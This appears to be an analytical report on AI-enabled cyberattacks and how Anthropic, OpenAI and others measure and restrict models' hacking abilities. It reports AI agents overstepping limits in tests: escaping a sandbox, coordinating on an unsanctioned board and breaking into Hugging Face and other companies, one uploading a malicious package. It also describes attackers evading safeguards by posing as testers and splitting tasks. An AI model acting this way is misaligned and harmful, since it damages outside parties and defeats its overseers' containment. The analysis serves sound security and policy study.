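Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which parts of the work AI had sped up and which parts ordinary tools could have handled. Anthropic itself had written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Klein's estimate that the work would have taken about ten people without AI is the nearest thing to an answer, but he did not explain how Anthropic arrived at it.

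Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes security researcher Daniel Card calling Anthropic's report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of trying to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

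Tentler's doubt is the easiest to answer. The attackers posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests and split the work into tasks that looked harmless. Claude would probably have done each task for an honest tester.

Anthropic also mistakenly overstated the attack's speed. It first wrote in its summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. Nobody types that fast, so the corrected rate still shows that software was directing the work, but ordinary scanning programs are at least as quick.

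Anthropic could read Claude's side of the operation, so its evidence that a model can do most of the work in a real intrusion is fairly strong, provided its account is honest. The evidence that Claude made the attackers more effective is much weaker, because four successes in thirty attempts might be better or worse than ten skilled people would have managed with the same tools.

### Anthropic's reports of 2026

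In June, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 had used it for lateral movement. Most attackers were therefore using the model to prepare attacks rather than to operate inside a victim's systems.

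Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

However, the scores combine the model's contribution with the attacker's threat profile and the actual or potential impact, so they do not measure uplift. A dangerous group could score fairly high even if Claude had added little. The median account used 16 techniques in each half of the year, and the most common techniques hardly changed, though activity shifted modestly from building malware towards exploring networks and extracting data.

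Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For detection to explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to other accounts. That seems a lot for six months, so some of the change was probably real. But the sample contains only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a change in which accounts were investigated thoroughly could have had the same effect as better detection.

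Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) aimed to assess uplift directly by considering the speed, scale and depth of attacks. The table compares three of its cases with the two from 2025.

| Case | Attacker | Organisations targeted | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | One criminal | At least 17 potentially affected | No separate count |
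| Espionage, November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | "A handful" |
| Espionage, September 2026 | Group with suspected links to the Russian state | More than 20 | Email stolen from at least eight |
| Espionage and vulnerability research, September 2026 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Three described |
| Political hacking, September 2026 | One French speaker | 42 | At least 14 |

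The success rates are weak evidence of which attackers gained most from AI, because a small political website is usually easier to break into than a defence ministry. Anthropic also had no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. It argues that AI made these attackers more capable because campaigns of this size would recently have required teams of skilled people. This is plausible, especially for the lone political hacker, who also built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records. But skilled individuals broke into many organisations before language models existed, and Anthropic does not say how skilled this hacker was.

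The cases are better evidence of capability. The Chinese-speaking group had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and it found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The political hacker used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and got into at least four websites with it. These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with its stronger Mythos and Fable models. Their safeguards may be the reason, but the company can only count the misuse it detects.

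Anthropic describes the attacks as familiar and says stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems caused most of the damage. It also warns against equating autonomy with harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. Safety frameworks that define danger by what a model can do without human intervention could miss such cases.

### Test incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed to be isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that its models escaped, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined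 the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

Hugging Face is a working company whose systems nobody had prepared as a target, so the incident is stronger evidence than a cyber range test that OpenAI's models could carry out an intrusion without human direction. It also shows that they could find and use a zero-day before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. However, the Critical threshold specifies "many" systems, while this incident involved only one company, and an attacker might not be able to afford hundreds of agents.

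The incident is weaker evidence about what ordinary users could do, because OpenAI tested its public safeguards afterwards and believed they would have prevented the attack. That finding does not address the risks inside the company, where the safeguards were reduced.

Many news reports said that the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski reject this description because it shifts the blame from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They say OpenAI had told the models to find complicated routes through a computer system, and the models did so. They are right about the failure of containment, but the rest of their account is too simple in light of METR's findings, because OpenAI had asked the agents to solve exploit tasks and hundreds of them attacked another company instead.

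Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real and found no attempt to hide what they had done.

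These incidents show that Claude could get into some systems outside a laboratory. They are less informative about how good it was at hacking, because breaking into a system takes less skill when its owners have protected it poorly. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Such a package could harm people who download it even if the model did not have to defeat strong defences.

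Meta and Google had similar incidents. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's model had broken into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). By then, four developers had models that could break into at least some real companies. The incidents don't show which developer's models are most capable, because a developer with better isolation would have had fewer incidents even if its models were just as capable.

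### What developers see and what they publish

A developer can investigate only its own users, and many attackers use more than one service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each developer might then see a few harmless-looking requests and miss the attack. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs on private computers.

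Stolen access keys make the evidence even less complete. Several groups in Anthropic's September report used keys they had taken from its customers, so their activity appeared to come from legitimate businesses. The political hacker ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys.

Developers also catch careless attackers more easily than careful ones, who are probably more skilled. This could make models look less useful to attackers than they are. But companies choose striking cases to publish, which has the opposite effect. Anthropic wrote that its September cases were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. They therefore don't show how common such attacks are.

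Commercial interest is harder to assess. A report about a foiled spying campaign advertises the developer's vigilance and, less directly, the power of its model. It may also support regulation that the company wants, as LeCun alleged. But Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had failed long enough to let the spies in, and it volunteered that Claude had invented results. These admissions make it unlikely that Anthropic made up the campaign. Outside checking is most needed for claims that only the developer can calculate, such as the 80% to 90% share.

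### Government warnings in late 2026

Evidence from government agencies avoids some of these problems, because victims can report attacks to them regardless of which model the attacker used. But agencies seldom see the attacker's conversations with the model, so they have to infer from the attack itself that AI was involved. The security firm Volexity found this difficult with a group it studied in 2025, because it could not rely on any single piece of evidence. It pointed to the speed and variety of the group's campaigns and to some nonsensical decisions.

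On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

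The Centre's account closely matches Anthropic's September report, which matters because the Centre doesn't sell a model. It is also some of the best evidence that AI has increased the number of attacks, which no test of a model can show. The rise began in the month OpenAI released Astra, but given the tools the Centre described, the timing is poor evidence that Astra caused it.

The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). Attacks on power or water companies come closer to the severe harm that safety frameworks address than most cases in developers' reports. But a campaign can target a power company without breaking into its systems, and an attacker who breaks into its office computers may still be unable to access the equipment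 that supplies electricity.

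## The argument that defenders gain more

When people worry about a model's hacking ability, developers often answer that defenders can use it too. Put together from their documents, the argument runs as follows:

1. The skills that let a model find and exploit flaws also help defenders find and fix them.
2. Defenders can use a new model before attackers have anything comparable, and they can use it on their own code.
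3. A repaired flaw stays repaired, so defenders' gains accumulate.
4. Giving defenders early or wide access therefore lowers the total risk.

The conclusion that defenders gain more matters when a developer decides which safeguards to add and who may use a model. It does not affect whether the model is rated High or Critical in OpenAI's framework, because that rating depends only on what the model can do.

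### Where developers make the argument

Anthropic made this argument in 2025, when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and fix flaws better and avoided training that mainly helped attackers. That December, OpenAI wrote that it wanted its models to bring "significant advantages for defenders, who are often outnumbered and under-resourced".

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, is more guarded. OpenAI divided its safeguards into those that hinder attackers and those that support defenders, and concentrated on the first kind at launch. But it expected powerful cyber abilities to "diffuse rapidly across the ecosystem", which implies that restrictions mostly delay attackers, and it thought that supporting defenders would be centrally important in the medium term.

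The Frontier Model Forum wrote in the same month that developers "must also weigh and consider defender benefits" when they judge cyber risk. It offered no method for doing so and said deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires input from security experts and policymakers as well as developers.

Anthropic acted on the argument most directly in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies that maintain important software and withheld it from everyone else. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the abilities that make models dangerous also make them "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws". In June, it added about 150 organisations, including power, water and health care providers. It wrote in *Expanding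 Project Glasswing* (2026) that it hoped to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders".

### Trusted access schemes

When OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026, anyone who logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities by default, under monitoring. Only people who often used the riskier abilities had to verify their identity. By September, OpenAI had reversed the default. In its tests, Astra wrote most of the exploits requested through Daybreak Blue, the version for verified defenders, but almost none of those requested with standard access.

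In June, Anthropic split one model into two products. Claude Fable 5 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, at first available only to Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, so they also catch some harmless requests. In a test where the classifiers blocked cybersecurity requests outright, Fable made no progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. Outsiders tried to evade them for more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

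Anthropic's timing was odd. On 2 June, it wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release such a model to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that did. By 9 June, it had released Fable and called the new safeguards robust enough. Testing was presumably well under way on 2 June, and Anthropic may have been waiting for the final results. But anyone who relied on the first statement would have expected a much later release.

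In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who it is for | Examples of permitted work | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations that test defences by attacking them | Developing exploits, authorised break-ins | Up to 75 |
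| Specialized | Teams that test systems such as power grids | The highest-severity techniques | Up to 25 |

Vetting can admit the wrong people or exclude legitimate defenders. The Forum warns that people can fake credentials, that trusted organisations can employ untrustworthy people, and that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. Anthropic has made the lowest tier fairly easy to join. An individual needs a paid account and proof of identity, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

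Stolen access keys are a more serious problem, because a thief gets the same access as the vetted customer. Anthropic had already seen attackers run whole campaigns on stolen keys. It now requires organisations in the scheme to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys even in the lowest tier.

### How far the skills overlap

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but attackers have much more use for exploits. A defender may want an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, but can often repair the flaw without one. Models can also differ more in their ability to exploit flaws than in their ability to find them. Opus 5, for example, was almost as good as Mythos 5 at crashing programs but much worse at taking control of them. A developer could therefore give defenders much of the benefit while withholding the ability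 that attackers need most.

Anthropic's own results support this. Its May report on the project, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used the public model Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Fixing a known flaw means writing a patch that doesn't break anything else, reviewing it, releasing it and persuading users to install it. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, but people still do much of the remaining work.

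### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Companies have fixed many flaws in code they own. In roughly the first month of Glasswing, its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Anthropic said in November that it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

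Open-source software, by contrast, often depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in it.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
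| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the rest may not be real flaws, because the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly may include false positives. But the number patched had risen by only 208 since early September, from 421 to 629. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 would take about three and a half years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

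Anthropic had acknowledged the problem by May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In October, it launched a free scanning service that projects can choose to join, and wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its funding did not match this bottleneck well, because most of it was credits for using the model, which can pay for draft patches but not for volunteers' time. At Glasswing's launch, it committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix flaws, but ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports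 that this fund also consists of credits.

### The dispute over Anthropic's count

VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, thinks the record is much worse. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, and the 629 from the summary on its dashboard. Garrity (2026) had noticed a similar gap in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and suspected that nobody was checking the data properly. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched" but not the ledger's "fixed", so outsiders can't reconcile the numbers. Both counts are low compared with the number of flaws reported. They also leave out most of the project's effect, because flaws that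 partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products never enter the ledger, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

VulnCheck also misreads the roughly 1,650 entries marked as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as findings that match another of Anthropic's own, but VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for VulnCheck's point.

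Its criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings are true positives, but this includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl had judged 25 of 34 published reports from the new scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Projects that have been audited less heavily than curl may get more from the service, but every rejected report still takes up a maintainer's time.

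Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The ledger has since let people check some of the findings, including flaws in OpenSSL, nginx and the Linux kernel.

### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Before the end of that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rivalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Sol had safeguards, so its release did not give attackers the same abilities. Open-weight models are a greater concern because nobody can restrict them after release. By July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 could complete AISI's simulated corporate network attack, though less often than Mythos Preview had in April.

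Open-weight models were still clearly weaker, but a lead of several months is short compared with the time repairs take. Maintainers usually have 90 days to prepare a patch, so a flaw reported on Glasswing's first day could have remained unpatched until July without anyone missing a deadline. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. This would give attackers less time to find the same flaws but put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind.

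### Patches that nobody installs

A patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how widely users have installed the patches. Some users never will, because they don't know about them, can't interrupt the machine's work, or own a device whose maker no longer issues updates.

A patch can make things worse for people who haven't installed it, since attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of discovering a flaw on their own this year, and would attack every affected system if they did. A patch reveals the flaw, 20% of systems go without it for the year, and attackers have a 50% chance of hitting each of those. The average risk to a system rises from 5% to 10%. Now suppose better models give attackers a 40% chance of discovering the flaw without the patch. The same patch then cuts the risk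 from 40% to 10%. These invented figures show why patching becomes more valuable as attackers' models improve, and why slow installation can cancel the benefit. Models also help attackers exploit known flaws faster, as Mythos Preview's exploits for known Linux flaws showed.

### Three claims that developers run together

Developers use the argument that defenders gain more to support three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that attackers may benefit first, that defenders will benefit more in the end, and that releasing a particular model does more good than harm.

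**Attackers gain in the short term.** Anthropic accepts that the period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly "presents new risks". In a draft it accidentally leaked, it warned of models whose exploits would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Three security groups, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, CyberScoop reports. The patching data and the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September fit this view.

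The main evidence against this argument is that attackers exploit few of the flaws that people find. Open Source Security (2026), a podcast, reported in an August interview with Garrity that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, even though the number of recorded flaws was far higher. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers, but the number could also be low because defenders patched the flaws in time.

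By November, the evidence was less reassuring. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. This implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. Attackers therefore seem likely to have a short-term advantage, though much of it may come from stolen passwords and old flaws rather than new ones.

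The best argument that defenders gain in the long term is that developers can search their code for flaws before they release it, so attackers can exploit only the flaws that remain. Companies with private source code also have information that attackers lack. And one repair to a widely used program protects everybody who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

However, a program that one model has searched thoroughly may still have flaws that a stronger one can find. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, found dozens of serious new flaws in Firefox months after Mozilla's repairs. Individual repairs last, but the program needs another search whenever models improve or its code changes. Finding software flaws also doesn't stop employees from giving away their passwords. The claim that defenders gain more in the long term is quite plausible for browsers, operating systems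 and large cloud services, whose owners can search constantly and install updates automatically. It is much less plausible for a small clinic with old equipment and no security staff.

Whether a release does more good than harm depends on what would have happened if the developer had kept the model back or given it to fewer people. There is a good case that Glasswing did more good. It gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could repair their own software, they found thousands of serious flaws, and Anthropic has reported no attackers using the model. However, Anthropic now holds details of thousands of unpatched flaws, which would be extremely valuable to a thief. It is also unclear how much of the benefit could have come from a public model.

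The defender argument supports a public release less strongly. Approved defenders can use Mythos 5 or Daybreak Blue whether or not the public versions are released, so releasing Fable or Astra adds little to their work. A public release does help small teams that only need their code reviewed, but its larger benefits are outside security, and the case for it depends on how well the safeguards hold.

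The best reply is OpenAI's expectation that these abilities will spread anyway. If attackers will soon have an equally good open-weight model, holding back one with safeguards prevents little harm and delays defenders. But this reasoning is weakest for the most capable models, which are months ahead of open-weight ones, and defenders most need the lead during those months. Neither company has published an estimate of how many attacks a release would prevent and how many it would enable. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest access tier with the US government, which gives outsiders a say in who may use the unblocked models but not in whether a public release is worth the risk.

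## Why cyber was treated less cautiously than biology

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added strict safeguards against biological weapons as a precaution, before they had firm evidence that the safeguards were necessary. Neither took a comparable step for hacking until 2026.

| Date | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic finds no catastrophic ability in the same model |
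| June 2025 | OpenAI forecasts High models | – |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | – |
| December 2025 | – | OpenAI starts planning for High models |
| February 2026 | – | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
| April 2026 | Anthropic judges the risk from Mythos Preview low | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public |
| September 2026 | OpenAI keeps its models at High with Astra | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |

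Anthropic protected Opus 4 with the safeguards of ASL-3, the level its policy then required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and blocked dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The other half of ASL-3 was a set of more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights, and therefore of its hacking ability. But the measures against misuse were meant only for those four kinds of weapon, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*.

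According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. The first it treated as High in cyber, GPT-5.3-Codex, came about seven months later, and OpenAI held it to a looser standard. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI official says that biological safeguards need "near perfection". OpenAI planned to give the general public only high-level answers to sensitive biology questions, without the detail a novice would need. But anyone who logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities under monitoring, and OpenAI released the model after testers had found several universal jailbreaks.

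### What the tests showed in 2025

Developers treated cyber less cautiously partly because language models could answer expert questions about virology well before they could carry out a long attack on a network. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the average expert on a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI's best model in spring 2025, o3, could not complete either of the company's simulated network attacks without being given part of the code.

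Anthropic also tested the two dangers differently. For biology, it ran a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, which is 2.53 times the internet-only score.

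Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic still concluded that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3, which was sensible with groups this small. It reports each of the two scores as plus or minus 13 points but doesn't explain the margin. If the margin is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6, which includes 2.8.

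The other biological results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would have ruled out ASL-3, and a score above 80% would have counted as evidence for it. Opus 4 also beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

Anthropic published no threshold scores for cyber. Opus 4 solved 3 of 14 hard challenges and 22 of 39 Cybench tasks, with up to thirty attempts at each. It also solved two of four small network challenges, including the first that any Claude model had solved without assistance. Anthropic concluded that the model did not have "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain".

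This judgement was probably right about what Opus 4 could do alone. But Anthropic's informal description of ASL-3 in cyber was about how much a model could help people, either by giving unsophisticated attackers substantial uplift or by letting elite ones work at greater scale. Anthropic ran no trial to measure that help, so it would have had trouble ruling out ASL-3 in cyber under the standard it used for biology. Three months later, it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code for data extortion.

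### The reasons for the difference

Developers have seldom compared the two dangers directly, so several of the usual explanations are inferences from their policies and not reasons they gave.

| Reason for less caution about cyber | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths in the worst case | Stated by Anthropic, in how it defines the risks its policy covers |
| Damage is easier to reverse | Inferred |
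| Society already has defences | Stated by Google, about protecting model weights |
| Value to defenders | Stated by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Commercial value | Inferred |
| Many capable attackers already exist | Inferred |
| Hacking skill is easier to measure | Developers state that biology is hard to test; the contrast with cyber is inferred |

The most important reason is the number of possible deaths. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, meaning "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic described cyber harm mostly in financial terms. It estimated that a typical attack on a large company does millions or tens of millions of dollars in damage, and that all attacks together directly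 cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

Cyberattacks can also kill people, for example by delaying urgent treatment at a hospital, and a long power cut in winter could cause deaths across a whole region. Google studied the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including attacks on critical national infrastructure. None of the attacks it studied killed anywhere near as many people as COVID-19, so Anthropic had a fair reason to put pandemics in a separate class. OpenAI can't rely on the same reason because its framework also counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm, and a successful attack on a national grid could cause that much.

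Which danger deserves more effort also depends on how likely each one is, not just on how bad its worst case would be. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of a pandemic that kills ten million people, and a 1-in-100 chance of a grid attack that kills 5,000. The expected deaths are 100 from the pandemic and 50 from the grid attack. If the pandemic were a tenth as likely, its expected deaths would fall to 10 and the grid attack would matter more. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. Google calls its own estimates of harm from biological and similar weapons "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

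One argument for treating cyber less cautiously is that its damage can be reversed. A company can restore its files from a backup and patch the flaw, whereas nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. This argument holds for ordinary ransomware but applies poorly to the harms that safety frameworks are about, such as patients dying during an outage, which can't be reversed. Many hospitals and factories also run old equipment that will never receive a patch, so attackers can use the same flaw against them again.

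A better argument is that developers could learn from cyber misuse as it happened. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI refused to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Developers could wait to some extent in cyber, because attackers misused their models constantly and most of the damage was limited. OpenAI and Anthropic could study those cases and then tighten their safeguards. But this depends on small attacks coming before large ones, which might not happen once a model can attack thousands of networks in a day.

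Google cited existing cyber defences as a reason not to recommend even costlier protection for model weights. Biological defences seem weaker. In June 2025, OpenAI was calling for better screening of synthetic DNA orders and earlier detection of new pathogens.

On speed and scale, however, the comparison favours more caution about cyber. A hacker needs only a computer, whereas a bioweapon maker needs a laboratory and materials, which OpenAI described as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Anthropic's experts also thought that a model would mostly help with biological weapons over long periods and many conversations, which gives monitors many chances to notice the misuse. An AI agent can finish a network intrusion in hours.

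Developers often said that their models' cyber abilities were valuable to defenders. OpenAI called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach" even when it declared Astra Critical. But biology has defenders too, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes using AI to spot biological threats earlier and develop countermeasures. AI also has commercial uses in biology. Anthropic describes the software company Benchling using Claude to help researchers structure their data, and Biomni using it to speed up the analysis of biological data.

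The two domains differ more in how much legitimate use a developer must block to stop dangerous requests. Anthropic expected its biological classifiers to interfere with only a narrow range of traffic. Hacking ability is much harder to separate from the abilities customers pay for. Anthropic attributed Opus 4's improved cyber scores to general gains in coding and in reasoning over long tasks, and a filter that catches exploit writing will also catch programmers testing their own software. No developer has said that it was less cautious about cyber to protect sales, but the commercial incentive is obvious. Developers may also have wanted to avoid blocking honest users, which is a legitimate reason, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

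The number of existing attackers matters because uplift measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. Thousands of people can already break into a company, so a model that trains one more adds little. Very few can design a new biological weapon, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to expertise that perhaps hundreds of specialists in the world have. But cybercrime is already so costly that even a small percentage increase would do a lot of damage. If models increased its cost by only 5%, the extra damage would be $5 billion to $50 billion a year, based on Anthropic's own range.

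The remaining difference is that hacking ability is easier to test. A tester can run an exploit to see whether it works, but nobody can test a model's biological ability by having it help make a weapon. OpenAI admitted that its biological assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions". Google had similar doubts, especially about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working in a laboratory. It looked at early results from a trial in which Panoplia Laboratories gave novices real laboratory work, some with language models and some with only the internet. Anthropic found that most experts considered tacit knowledge important but that some thought it overrated as a barrier.

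A wider safety margin makes sense where tests are less reliable, so this reason justifies some of the difference. But testers can check only whether a model can hack. It is as hard in cyber as in biology to measure how much the model helps an attacker and how much harm follows, and developers had hardly tried until 2026. The precision of the cyber tests probably made developers more confident than they should have been.

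### "Cannot rule out" in the two domains

OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" for cyber in February 2026, when it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It required less evidence to keep a model at High in biology. The system card for Astra gives results on four tests relevant to that level.

| Test for High biology | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
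| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra met three of the four marks, and OpenAI kept it at High. It met one of the three only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI had left GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cyber because it met only two of the three marks for that level.

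OpenAI had some reason to treat the two differently. The four biological tests all measure much the same laboratory skills, so falling short on one is weaker evidence that a model lacks ability. OpenAI meant its three cyber tests to cover separate skills. Counting refusals as correct in biology is also partly a technical correction, since a model that declines to answer may know the answer. For cyber, OpenAI's framework instead calls for testing a version that rarely refuses. Even so, OpenAI applied safeguards after a near miss in biology but not after one in cyber.

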